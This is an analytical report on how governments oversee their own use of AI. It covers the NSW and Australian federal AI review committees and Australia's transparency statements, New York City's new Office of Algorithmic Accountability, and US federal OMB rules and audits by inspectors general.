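In 2021, New South Wales set up a committee to review agencies' AI proposals. The following year it became the first Australian state to require both internal assessments and, above a certain level of risk, outside review. iTnews' *Data and Digital Ministers agree to national AI framework* reports that Western Australia was the second to introduce AI risk assessments. All of Australia's governments then agreed on a national framework that encourages review bodies but does not require them.

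An agency in New South Wales first rates its own AI system with the state's AI Assessment Framework. The government worked on the current version with the science agency CSIRO and introduced it in January 2026 (Gliddon, 2026, *Australian government establishes committee to oversee agency AI use*). If the rating is high or critical, the agency must send the system to the AI Review Committee. The committee gives advice, but the agency keeps "full decision-making authority and accountability", according to the committee's official page, Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*.

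The page lists twelve members, ten of whom work outside the government. The chair is Edward Santow, a former national Human Rights Commissioner who now co-directs a university institute on technology and human rights. The other outside members include data scientists, a cybersecurity specialist, an insurer's chief privacy officer and the head of a non-profit institute for responsible AI. The two officials are an assistant police commissioner and Laura Christie, the state's chief information and digital officer. Christie also leads delivery of government technology platforms, so the committee may have to review projects that she wants to launch. This conflict is manageable because ten of the twelve members are outsiders. A greater weakness is that no member's listed job is to represent patients, tenants or people on benefits.

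Santow became the committee's first independent chair in September 2025. InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office* said the committee had 16 members at the time, so it has apparently shrunk.

Little information about the committee's work is public. According to Brookes, in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework*, the committee passed about a dozen projects in its first year and asked for changes to every one first. They included health and emergency services projects and a system that matches faces to speed up background checks on people who work with children. The requests for changes show that the committee did not merely approve what agencies sent it, but they do not show how large the changes were or whether agencies kept to them after launch. Digital NSW's page lists no cases, advice or agency responses, so outsiders cannot calculate how often agencies follow the advice.

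It is also unclear how many systems the committee should have reviewed. The state's Ombudsman counted more than 275 AI and automated decision tools and found "little evidence of any external or independent assessment", as iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector* reports. Many of these tools may be low-risk or older than the review rules. But the committee relies on agencies to rate their systems honestly, and agencies do not have to submit tools they rate as medium risk.

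### What reaches the federal committee

The federal government promised its own AI Review Committee in November 2025, in a plan for AI in the public service, and announced the members on 22 June 2026. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which writes the government's policies on digital technology, runs it. According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), the committee gives non-binding advice on:

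- new uses of AI that still have a high risk rating after the agency has added its safeguards (the "residual" risk), before launch;
- new uses that the agency itself considers highly sensitive, complex or novel, also before launch;
- serious incidents, after the agency has finished its own response and repairs.

For the first two, the committee helps agencies consider whether their controls, safeguards and governance are appropriate, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI Review Committee*. For incidents, it can review how the agency responded and draw lessons for the rest of the government.

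All six members are officials:

| Member | Post |
|---|---|
| Chris Fechner (chair) | Chief executive of the DTA |
| Kate Conroy | General manager of the AI Safety Institute |
| Carly Kind | Privacy Commissioner |
| Michelle McGuinness | National Cyber Security Coordinator |
| Jo Talbot | Acting deputy commissioner, Australian Public Service Commission |
| Andrew Watson | Deputy commissioner and chief data officer, Australian Taxation Office |

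The committee had held its first meeting by mid-July. The DTA promised to publish the terms of reference after that meeting and communiqués from later ones. The announcement left several details to these documents, including what a member should do when their own agency submits a system and whether the public will learn what the committee advised.

Robodebt might not have reached this committee, because the committee's remit is AI and Robodebt's central step was simple division. The Attorney-General is working separately on rules for automated decisions, which would also cover simple programs. Even if officials had counted Robodebt as AI, they would have rated its risk themselves, and the same officials told cabinet that the way income was assessed would not change.

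### One system's route to the committee and back

Suppose a federal agency pays a travel subsidy to people with disabilities and wants a machine-learning model to choose which claims its staff should check. The second version of the federal AI policy, in force since December 2025, requires the agency to assess every new use of AI. This use falls within the policy's scope, so the agency names an official accountable for it, enters it in an internal register and completes an impact assessment.

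The project team tests the model on 10,000 old claims that staff had found to be correct. The model wrongly flags 400 of them, or 4%, but the error rate is much higher for people with irregular working hours. It flags 180 of their 1,000 claims, or 18%, compared with 220 of the other 9,000, or about 2.4%. The team rates the risk as high because the errors would disproportionately affect people with irregular incomes, whom averaging also hurt.

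As a safeguard, the agency then requires an officer to read the file and call the person before changing any payment. The agency must now decide how much risk remains. If it decides that this check reduces the risk to medium, the system does not have to go to the committee unless the agency considers it highly sensitive, complex or novel. Canada's scoring has a similar weakness. The agency should test whether officers catch the model's mistakes before lowering its risk rating, as Green recommends.

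In this case the agency keeps the rating at high and sends its documents to the committee before launch. The committee advises the agency to run the model for three months without acting on the flags, and to retrain it on more claims from people with irregular hours. The agency agrees to retrain the model. It is free to shorten the trial, and cuts it to one month because it wants to launch before the new financial year. The accountable official approves the launch, and the agency repeats the impact assessment every year.

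A year later, a software update skips the officer's check, and 600 people lose their subsidy for two weeks. The committee's role in the incident begins only after the agency has restored the payments and repaired the fault. It can then ask why no test caught the fault and warn other agencies about the same mistake. Its tasks do not include helping people while their payments are stopped, so they would have to complain to the agency or the Ombudsman.

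### Whether advice from officials is enough

Before the federal committee existed, researchers from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, told a parliamentary inquiry that federal policy might be weak because no body could impose stronger requirements. The DTA could only advise agencies, and the Ombudsman could only investigate them. Parliament of Australia's *Policy and regulatory environment*, a chapter of the inquiry's report, also records a warning from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) that agencies tend to judge their own compliance too optimistically. The new committee has not solved either problem, because it advises and agencies decide what to send it.

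Lucy Poole, the DTA's deputy chief executive, defends the arrangement by arguing that the agency using a system must remain responsible for it. In a speech to the heads of agencies' audit committees, she urges agencies to seek the review committee's advice early enough to shape the design (Poole, 2026). Her defence has some merit. If the review committee could approve systems, a department could blame it when one failed, and members who meet occasionally cannot know a system as well as the people who run it. The changes agencies made in New South Wales also suggest that advice can work without legal force.

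Robodebt is the strongest evidence against relying on advice alone. The lawyers had raised the right problem in 2014, and officials left it out of the proposal that cabinet approved. It is not clear that more expert advice, given privately to the same officials, would have changed anything, but publishing the advice might have. Canada requires departments to publish their peer reviews, at least in summary. Australia could go further and make agencies publish their reasons for rejecting any of the committee's advice. Agencies would still make the decision and be responsible for it, but members of parliament could ask about the advice before a system launched.

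The membership drew criticism before anyone was appointed. In late 2025 the office of Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, confirmed that members would come from the public service. iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* contrasted this with the government's habit of using private-sector experts on digital policy, and with an earlier review that had urged the public service to "look out, not in". The DTA says the six members bring a broad range of expertise. Officials know how agencies work and can read sensitive material that an outside academic might not be allowed to see. One member, the Privacy Commissioner, works for a regulator with its own legal powers.

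However, the chair runs the agency that writes the AI policy and supports the adoption of AI, and another member is a senior official at the tax office, which uses automation heavily. Poole told the audit committees that the ANAO had found the tax office's arrangements for governing AI only partly effective. The tax office accepted all seven recommendations, and Poole argued that it was ahead of most agencies because it at least had arrangements to audit. That may be true, but it suggests that agencies need more outside expertise, and New South Wales has shown that a government can bring it in. The federal committee, unlike New York City's oversight office, was also not set up by law, so a later government could abolish it without parliament's approval.

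*Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government spent almost $200,000 searching for members of a separate advisory body of AI experts, then scrapped the body a few months after announcing it. The government had also dropped a plan for ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. It answers such criticism with its National AI Plan of December 2025, in which it promises to manage risks and refine its approach as technology changes. One committee member, Conroy, specialises in AI safety, but no outsider has a seat. Bodies such as the Australian Human Rights Commission have asked for an independent AI commissioner created by law, but have not got one.

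### What agencies tell the public

Since February 2025, most federal agencies have had to publish an AI transparency statement, a short account of how they use AI and protect the public. Defence and intelligence bodies are exempt. The statements could help outsiders notice a risky system that an agency never sent to the committee. Two research teams checked them in the second half of 2025.

For *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) searched the internet and agencies' websites and compared their results with official lists. They found 110 statements, some of them voluntary, and 30 more bodies that the rule might cover but for which they could find no statement. The DTA gave them a list of 92 agencies that it apparently regarded as compliant, including a preventive health agency that had ceased operations in 2014.

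| Finding | Statements out of 110 |
|---|---|
| The agency does not use AI | 14 |
| Unclear whether the agency uses AI | 5 |
| No mention of an accountable official | 11 |
| An official exists, but no name, role or contact details | 7 |
| Nothing about human oversight | 14 |
| Repeats the official wording on the public's contact with AI | 19 |

The last row shows a fault in the rule itself. Agencies must describe uses where the public may "directly interact with, or be significantly impacted by, AI" without human review. The Treasury denies any such use in almost the same words, which could mean that the public never interacts directly with its AI, that the AI has only minor effects, or that it has major effects and a person checks the results. Weatherall and colleagues recommend asking three separate questions instead. Some agencies wrote much better statements. IP Australia, which registers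 trade marks, described a fully automated tool that checks them and explained how the public uses it.

Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, looked for statements from 173 bodies in November 2025 and found 101, leaving 72 bodies without one. Weatherall and colleagues counted only 30 without one, but they had excluded bodies that another agency's statement might cover. The typical statement was about 500 words long and written at a college reading level, and only 41% of the statements defined AI.

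Pan and colleagues also used the AI model GPT-5 to mark each statement on four tests of plain language, and checked a sample of ten by hand. The statements averaged 1.55 out of 4, and none passed the test for simple words. The marking was strict, counting words such as "assess" and "prepare" as bureaucratic. Other government documents scored only slightly better, at 1.84.

The two studies seem to disagree about monitoring. Pan and colleagues found that over 92% of statements mentioned it, whereas Weatherall and colleagues wrote that very few set out how the agency monitors or evaluates its AI. They probably counted different things. Pan and colleagues would count a sentence promising regular review, even though such a promise doesn't specify who checks the system, how often, or what error rate would make the agency stop using it.

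Poole had told Information Age that the statements only had to give an overview of intended use. In March 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) put links to the statements on one page, as Weatherall and colleagues had recommended. But the DTA's *Australian Government AI transparency statements* states that the agency does not validate their contents. The internal registers and impact assessments that the new policy requires would be far more useful to an outsider, but agencies do not have to describe either in their statements.

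The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and iTnews reports that only four disclosed that they did so. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require many federal agencies to describe automated decisions in their privacy policies. This duty is set by law, whereas the AI policy and its standard for transparency statements set no consequences for agencies that ignore them.

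## New York City's Office of Algorithmic Accountability

In November 2025, New York's city council voted to create the Office of Algorithmic Accountability to review the AI that city agencies use. The vote followed eight years of effort and several weaker measures. Unlike Australia's federal committee, the office has a basis in law, which requires the mayor to set it up. It will assess tools before launch, write standards and take complaints. The council calls the office independent, but leaves the mayor's administration to build it, and the council's announcements do not mention a power to switch a system off.

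### The task force and the algorithms officer

In December 2017, the council passed a law to set up a task force on automated decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) reports that the task force, which Mayor Bill de Blasio launched in 2018, took almost a year to hold its first public meeting and 18 months to publish a report.

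The task force had a weak legal position. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 49 of 2018* exempted information if disclosing it would interfere with police work, compromise public safety or reveal proprietary information. An agency that had bought a scoring tool from a company therefore had a legal reason to withhold its details from the task force. All three chairs were also city officials, and the ADS Task Force described its proposals as "consensus-based". Consensus gives every member, including the officials whose colleagues run the systems, a veto over stricter proposals.

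At the task force's suggestion, de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer. Under his *Executive Order 50* of 2019, the officer advised agencies, kept up with research and wrote a report every two years. The director of the Mayor's Office of Operations, who had also chaired the task force, chaired a steering committee of senior officials that met every quarter.

A mayor can issue an executive order, or revoke a predecessor's, without a council vote. De Blasio's successor, Eric Adams, eliminated the post in 2022 and gave its work to a new Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which runs the city's technology.

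### The yearly list of tools

In December 2021, the New York City Council followed its earlier attempt with a firmer law, now known as Local Law 35, which requires each agency to report every algorithmic tool it used in the previous year. Agencies must describe each tool's purpose and data, explain what they do with the results, and say whether a vendor was involved. *Local Law No. 35 of 2022* allows them to leave out information if disclosing it would break another law, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation.

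Agencies had already reported 21 tools for 2021 under de Blasio's order, according to New York City's *2021 Algorithmic Tools Reporting*. The later figures come from the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools reported | 31 | 46 | 55 | 86 |
| Agencies that reported at least one | 11 | 14 | 13 | 19 |

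The latest rise, 56% in a year, is the largest so far, though better reporting may explain some of it. The health department listed 17 tools, the Mayor's Office 12 and OTI itself eight.

In 2025, 58 agencies took part and 39 of them reported no tools, including the housing authority and the probation department. Some of these agencies are tiny and may well have none to report. But a tool belongs on the list only if it uses machine learning, prediction or a similar method, and makes or helps make decisions that materially affect the public. Each agency applies these criteria to its own tools and does not have to publish its reasons for leaving one out. For example, the city's 2023 AI plan includes a picture from a finance department pilot that used laser scans of buildings to find changes relevant to property assessments, but the department reported no tools for 2025. The pilot may have ended,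 or officials may have decided that it did not meet the criteria.

Simple programs like Robodebt can escape too, because they may fail the first test.

The entries are good by the standards of public registers. The Administration for Children's Services (ACS), the city's child protection agency, handles about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance staff can re-examine about 3,000 of them. Since May 2018, a model has helped choose which ones. It ranks open investigations by the chance that the agency will substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months, and the staff review those at the top. ACS states that neither these reviewers nor the original investigators see the scores. Canada's register seldom gives this much detail about how people use a system.

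A reader still cannot tell whether the model works, because the entry does not include the test results. ACS trained the model on about 815,000 past observations and tested it on another 205,000. For a newer model, ACS made sure that no family appeared in both the training and test data, but it does not mention this precaution for the older one. If the same families are in both sets, a model can score well partly because it was trained on them, and it will then do worse on families new to the agency.

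The model's inputs are also in some doubt. City & State reports that it uses variables associated with income and class, such as neighbourhood and family size. ACS names earlier investigations and time in foster care. The two accounts could both be right, since ACS retrained the model in 2025 and may have described only the main inputs. Dutch inspectors settled a similar question about OxRec by reading the code. An overseer in New York would need the same access to the code, which a list does not give outsiders.

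### The action plan and the chatbot

Adams's administration hired a director of AI and in 2023 published an AI Action Plan with 37 goals, including guidance for agencies and a process for assessing the risks of AI projects. OTI later said it had "addressed" 35 of the 37, a word that covers both finished and barely started work. City & State could not establish which goals the city had completed.

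The council's main complaint was that agencies could ignore the plan. The New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office* (2025) describes the plan's guidance as voluntary and without enforcement. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the council's technology committee, called the plan "words on a page". OTI's spokesperson, Ray Legendre, replied that the city had convened a panel of experts, issued preliminary guidance and held public listening sessions. None of these steps requires an agency to test a tool before using it.

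In October 2023, the city launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website. Reporters at The Markup, a news site, tested it the following March. It told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in New York. The reporters found these errors by asking questions to which they already knew the answers, without needing the code or the training data. The city could have asked the same questions before launch.

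### The technology office's objection

Gutiérrez first proposed a dedicated office in an October 2023 bill, which lapsed at the end of the council's session (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 1223*, 2023). She introduced it again in February 2024. OTI opposed the new version at a hearing that October.

In testimony transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024), Alex Foard objected on behalf of OTI that the bill "may unintentionally dismantle" both OTI's work on a risk assessment process and the staffing arrangements behind the yearly list. Foard also objected that the new office would take over some duties of the city's Commission on Human Rights, which investigates discrimination.

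According to citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion of Intro 199* (2024), Gutiérrez asked which unintended effects OTI had in mind and pointed out that Adams supported a similar bill at state level. OTI answered by describing the process it was building and its efforts to fit in with existing frameworks.

The objection about human rights has some force. A person who suspects that a city algorithm discriminated against them could now complain to two bodies, and the Dutch data protection authority decided against a separate desk for algorithms partly to avoid this kind of confusion. OTI's concern for its review process looks weaker in hindsight. State auditors found that in April 2026, eighteen months after the hearing, the process was still in development and agencies took part voluntarily, so a new office could hardly have done it much damage.

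Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union opposed all three bills in their 2024 form because they lacked clear requirements and covered too little, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz* (2024). He wanted comprehensive rules with impact assessments.

### What the three laws let the office do

The council amended the bills and passed them on 25 November 2025, the main one by 48 votes to 0. The council calls the package the GUARD Act. All three bills have since become law, as intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* shows.

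| Law | Original bill | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 188 | Int. 199 | Creates the office and gives it most of its tasks |
| Local Law 193 | Int. 926 | Requires the office to set basic standards for agencies' use of AI |
| Local Law 195 | Int. 1024 | Requires the office to list the AI systems it has assessed before launch |

The office's most important task is the pre-deployment assessment. According to the official summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office assesses the risks of a tool's intended use. This is the right focus, because the same model can be fairly harmless in one use and dangerous in another. In February 2025, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS) began scoring children whose families receive its support services on the likelihood of a future finding of abuse or neglect. Senior staff use the ranking to decide which families'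 planning meetings need an ACS specialist. An assessor would have to consider what would happen if someone later used the same ranking to decide which parents to investigate.

The summary does not mention any requirement that agencies wait for the assessment or accept its result. An earlier version of the list bill, summarised in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1024* (2024), called for a list of tools "approved for use by agencies", updated every six months and naming whoever had approved each one. The final version instead covers systems that the office has assessed, so a tool can appear on the published list without having been approved.

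The published list will also leave out tools that agencies already use, unless the office treats a retrained version as a new launch. The ACS model from 2018, for example, went into use long before the office existed. The office may analyse such tools, but the law on the list covers only assessments made before deployment.

Local Law 193 requires compliance standards for agencies that develop, buy or use "public-impacting" AI. The council expects the standards to cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation, but left their content to the office. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained to the council that the bills did not specify what the standards should be or how anyone would audit against them.

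Leaving the details to specialists is defensible, because a council cannot rewrite a law each time testing methods improve. But it also lets the office adopt standards so general that every tool meets them. A useful standard for a child protection model would, for example, specify how often the model may wrongly flag a family and require the agency to report that rate separately for each ethnic group.

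John Paul Farmer, chief technology officer under de Blasio, worried more about whether reviews would be fast enough for agencies and flexible enough to let them experiment with low-risk tools. The office can reconcile the two concerns by spending little time on a tool that sorts emails and much more on one that ranks families.

The office must also run a website for public comments and questions about specific tools and set up a procedure for complaints. The bill Gutiérrez introduced covered complaints about possible discrimination. The summary of the final version covers complaints about the city's use of algorithmic tools in general, so a shopkeeper misled by a city chatbot could also complain. A parent whose case a model chose for a second review is less likely to complain, because they cannot easily find out that this happened.

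The power to take **corrective action** is the least clear. The 2024 bill did not include it and let the director only analyse tools, advise agencies and make recommendations, so the council evidently wanted something stronger. The phrase could cover anything from training staff to withdrawing a tool. Neither the official summary nor the New York City Council's announcement of the vote explains it or mentions a power to suspend a tool, fine an agency or order changes against an agency's will. Gutiérrez has promised "enforceable standards" and an office that steps in when tools harm people. Whether the office can overrule an agency will remain unclear until it tries to stop a tool that the agency wants to keep.

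However, an order from the office may matter less than the mayor's support. The mayor appoints the heads of most city agencies and can tell them to stop using a tool immediately. The office could therefore be effective without binding power if the mayor agrees with it.

### How independent the office is

The bill that Gutiérrez introduced in 2024, the New York City Council's *Int. No. 199*, does not support the description of the office as "independent" in the council's announcement. Under that text, the mayor appointed the director, and the city's technology commissioner set up the office in consultation with the commissioner of investigation. The director had no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. If the mayor removed the director, the mayor only had to appoint another within 90 days. The mayor could also choose staff and add to the director's duties.

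The council changed parts of the bill before the vote, and its summaries of the final version do not cover appointments. Even so, the director will most likely serve at the mayor's pleasure, because the mayor's administration is responsible for creating the office and the council has not announced any safeguard such as a fixed term.

This would be a problem even with a well-meaning mayor, because the Mayor's Office and OTI together reported 20 of the 86 tools on the latest list. The director would have to assess systems that belong to the city's main technology agency and to the mayor, who can dismiss the director. The director might therefore be reluctant to give an unfavourable assessment of a project the mayor favours.

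The office's limited access to agencies' tools is another weakness. The 2024 bill let the director analyse tools "provided to the office by an agency" as part of the director's duty to collaborate with agencies. It gave the director no right to demand code or data from a reluctant agency or its vendor. The final summary refers more broadly to tools that city agencies use, but also includes no such right. The law behind the 2018 task force protected proprietary information, and the new office could face the same obstacle if vendors refuse to cooperate.

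The office is better protected than the algorithms officer was. First, Local Law 188 amends the city charter, New York's equivalent of a constitution, so a mayor cannot abolish the office alone. Second, the office must report a summary of its assessments to both the mayor and the council. Council members can then question agencies in public about a tool that did badly, even if the mayor would prefer to handle the matter quietly.

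The office is thus separate from most of the agencies it reviews, but probably not from the mayor who runs them. Despite its legal basis, it resembles agency-led oversight more than a regulator like the Dutch data protection authority. The council could make the office more like the one it describes by giving the director a fixed term and a legal right to see vendors' systems.

### What the state's auditors found

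New York City already has an overseer whom the mayor cannot dismiss. The State Comptroller, elected by voters statewide, audits both city and state agencies. The current comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's AI governance in 2023. It covered January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled agencies including the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), the police, the education department and the buildings department.

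The auditors found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". Smart Cities Dive reports that agencies had to disclose certain uses of AI each year, but that the city had no rules or guidance on how to use it. DiNapoli recommended adopting a common framework for AI, identifying the gaps in existing policies, and introducing policies to fill them.

On 27 August 2026, DiNapoli reported in a follow-up that the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations by April. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city had developed definitions, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, convened a steering committee and started work on risk assessments. But agencies underwent those assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis", and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. OTI had not yet set requirements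 for approving a tool, checking the quality of its data, or monitoring its accuracy and bias.

The new laws had been enacted by then, but the office had not begun its work. The laws would address some of the auditors' findings better than others.

| What the auditors found | What the new laws offer |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments are voluntary | The office assesses tools before launch, though an agency's duty to wait for the result is unclear |
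| No consistent standards across the city | The office must write them |
| No formal process for the public's concerns | A website for comments and a complaints procedure |
| No complete inventory of AI tools | Little: the new list covers only systems that the office has assessed |

OTI responded to the follow-up by pointing to the record number of tools in its latest yearly list. The longer list is a fair sign of effort, but it does not address the auditors' complaint that the city depends on agencies to report their own tools. To test the list, someone would have to compare it with what agencies buy and run, for instance by searching contracts for software that makes predictions about people. The new office could do this in its first year without new legal powers if the mayor gave it access to the contracts.

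State Comptroller DiNapoli, like other auditors, can recommend changes but cannot order them. The city had three years between the two reports to carry out three recommendations. DiNapoli has also found that the state government has no effective framework for its own agencies' AI, so the city has no effective state framework to copy.

### Where the office stands

The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026. In July, City Hall told reporters that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six posts. Route Fifty reports that, as of 1 September, City Hall had announced nothing further about the office's work or plans.

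Gutiérrez had foreseen the risk of a stall. When the bills passed, her office was already drafting a memo on the subject for Zohran Mamdani, who was about to succeed Adams as mayor. McDonough (2026) reports in *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* that Mamdani tends to avoid AI personally and faces calls both to expand the city's use of it and to restrain it. The new administration has not published its own guidance for agencies, and existing uses largely continue.

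Six people could start on the riskiest systems, but they would also have to write the standards, answer the public and review new tools. The yearly list grew by 31 tools in 2025. Gutiérrez argued when the bills passed that oversight without "real staff" becomes a slogan. The council can press for more staff, since it votes on the city's budget and Julie Menin, who sponsored the law on standards, is now its speaker.

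The public's main source of information is still the yearly list, which the city publishes by the end of March and which covers the tools agencies reported using in the previous calendar year. If an agency started to score families with a new model in January 2026, New Yorkers may not read about it until March 2027.

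## How US federal agencies review their own AI, and who checks them

A US federal agency that wants to use an AI system does the first review itself, under rules written by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and supervises the agencies. Inspectors general, who work inside the departments, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, then check how well agencies follow the rules. Neither can order an agency to stop using a system. Congress created a separate watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, for secret counterterrorism programmes. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed most of the board's members and about 17 inspectors general within a few days.

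### What the budget office requires

The current rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo usually called M-25-21. It replaced a Biden administration memo but kept much of its structure. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, agencies must still have a chief AI officer and list their AI uses each year, and larger ones must still have a board to govern AI. At least 57 agencies had appointed a chief AI officer by July 2024.

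M-25-21 covers AI that agencies, including independent regulators, build, buy or have contractors run for them. It exempts AI that is part of a national security system, such as an intelligence database or a weapon, which other policies cover. The memo also states that it creates no rights for the public, so someone refused a benefit partly because of an untested model can't sue the agency for breaking it, though other laws may help. Canada's directive has the same weakness.

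The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the definition, under which a system's output must be "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The OMB memo lists purposes presumed to be high-impact, such as deciding who is eligible for federal benefits, but an agency can decide that a particular system used for one of them does not meet the definition.

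Agencies can argue about whether an AI output is the "principal" basis for a decision. An agency might say that its model only ranks claims for checking and that the examiner's judgement is the real basis. The Dutch probation service described OxRec in a similar way, yet officers' final judgements usually matched the tool's category. The answer depends on how often staff depart from the output, which an agency may not know before launch.

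### The seven minimum practices

A high-impact system must follow seven minimum practices. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says* and Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describe most of them. The right-hand column applies them to a hypothetical model that picks tax returns for audit.

| Practice | What the tax agency might do |
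|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run the model on old returns with known audit results, and count the honest taxpayers it picks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, the data, the possible harm and who accepts the remaining risk |
| Monitoring | Compare the model's choices with audit results every few months, separately for each income group |
| Training | Teach auditors what a high score does and does not mean |
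| Human oversight | Let auditors drop a case that the model picked |
| Remedies or appeals | Tell taxpayers how to challenge the result |
| Feedback | Ask auditors, taxpayers and their advisers about problems |

Agencies had until April 2026 to put the practices in place. According to Hunton, they must pause or stop any high-impact system that does not comply.

The impact assessment includes an independent review. The reviewer must not have worked on the system's development but can be a colleague in the same agency. The memo, in a copy published by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, makes the chief AI officer responsible for setting up the review process. The review must come before "risk acceptance", when an official formally takes responsibility for the remaining risk. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, policy gives the task of setting up the review process to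 the agency's own data and AI officer.

The reviewer is therefore independent of the project but not of the agency. Colleagues who did not write the software can catch a lot, because they notice assumptions that its developers no longer question. But they have the same bosses as the developers and may want those bosses to approve a future project. Canada's guide tells departments to choose outside reviewers.

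A chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, but must explain in writing why following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical work. Hunton notes that agencies must publish their waivers with a justification. This is better than allowing unpublished exceptions, because a journalist can ask why a system that ranks benefit claims went into use untested. However, a list of waivers includes only the practices that an officer has formally decided to skip, so an empty list could mean that an agency follows every rule or that it has not checked. The list also leaves out every system that the agency did not label high-impact.

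### The chief AI officer's two jobs

OMB tells agencies to appoint a chief AI officer to "champion their agency's AI goals". A White House fact sheet, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates". The same officers oversee compliance, arrange the independent reviews and grant waivers.

There is a reasonable case for combining the jobs. Someone who helps a team launch its system can build in safeguards early, whereas a separate compliance office might see the system only when it is nearly finished. Delay can also harm people, for instance when a veteran waits months for a decision that a good tool could speed up. But an officer whose success depends on adoption has a reason to describe a system as low-impact, choose a friendly reviewer or waive an inconvenient test.

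The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, examined how the department managed AI chat tools that staff could use in patients' care. FedScoop, a site that covers federal technology, reports that leaders' emphasis on removing barriers to innovation "influenced oversight decisions" and that AI leaders had prioritized rapid access to the tools. The inspector general was concerned that the department had therefore overlooked high-impact uses of the tools and was not managing risk sufficiently.

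M-25-21 calls for both speed and safeguards. The department's efforts to cut bureaucracy were consistent with the memo, but the inspector general used the memo's rules on risk to criticise the result. An official who has to choose between speed and safeguards under pressure will probably choose speed, because people will see the launch but usually won't notice a missing safeguard.

### What the inventories show and leave out

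The inventories agencies released in early 2026 were much longer than the previous ones. FedScoop reports that the Treasury's list grew from 54 uses to 129, including 61 at the IRS. At least 16 of the IRS uses involved information technology, and the Treasury classed only one of those as high-impact. That could well be right, since a tool that helps programmers write code does not determine how much tax anyone owes. Across the government, agencies classed about one use in eight as high-impact.

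The public list shows only some of the IRS's uses of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that the IRS's internal inventory had 126 active uses in June 2025. Of these, 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research and development. That leaves 61, the same number as on the Treasury's list, so outsiders could read about fewer than half. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model detects tax fraud would help people avoid detection. But the IRS uses AI to select audits, and taxpayers have good reason to want an outsider to examine that kind of system.

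GAO found that even the IRS's internal inventory omitted some of the agency's uses of AI and did not explain how every tool would help the agency. GAO had already recommended inventory corrections in an earlier review, when it found about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI at 20 of 23 agencies and made 35 recommendations on how agencies manage AI.

The Department of Agriculture listed about 84 uses and relied on its staff to report them once a year. According to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*, the department's inspector general warned that self-reporting can create "a false sense of security" and contribute to shadow AI, or tools staff use without the agency's knowledge. New York's state auditors made the same complaint about New York City's list.

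### What inspectors general can find

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, who audits the agency, investigates fraud and reports to both its head and Congress. The president appoints the inspectors general of the main departments with the Senate's consent. Inspectors general choose most of their own audits, and the law entitles them to the agency's records, so they can read documents that an agency would not put in a public inventory. They can recommend changes but cannot impose them.

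The agriculture department's inspector general published *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* in May 2026, a month after the department missed the deadline for the minimum practices. MeriTalk reports that the department had also failed to write a policy on generative AI by December 2025, and that it had prioritised introducing AI over security and governance. The inspector general recommended that the department meet OMB's requirements, keep its inventory up to date, and assess each tool's risks before allowing it on the network. The department agreed to all four of the report's recommendations.

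The IRS has its own inspector general, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). TIGTA is part of the Treasury but operates independently, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). In a report on how the IRS manages the risks of AI, issued on 24 September 2026, TIGTA found that the IRS was using high-impact systems without having completed their impact assessments.

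TIGTA also looked for evidence that the IRS had checked the data behind its models. IRS managers said they had checked it. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that only one of five cases had documents describing the testing. Managers acknowledged that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made record-keeping a priority.

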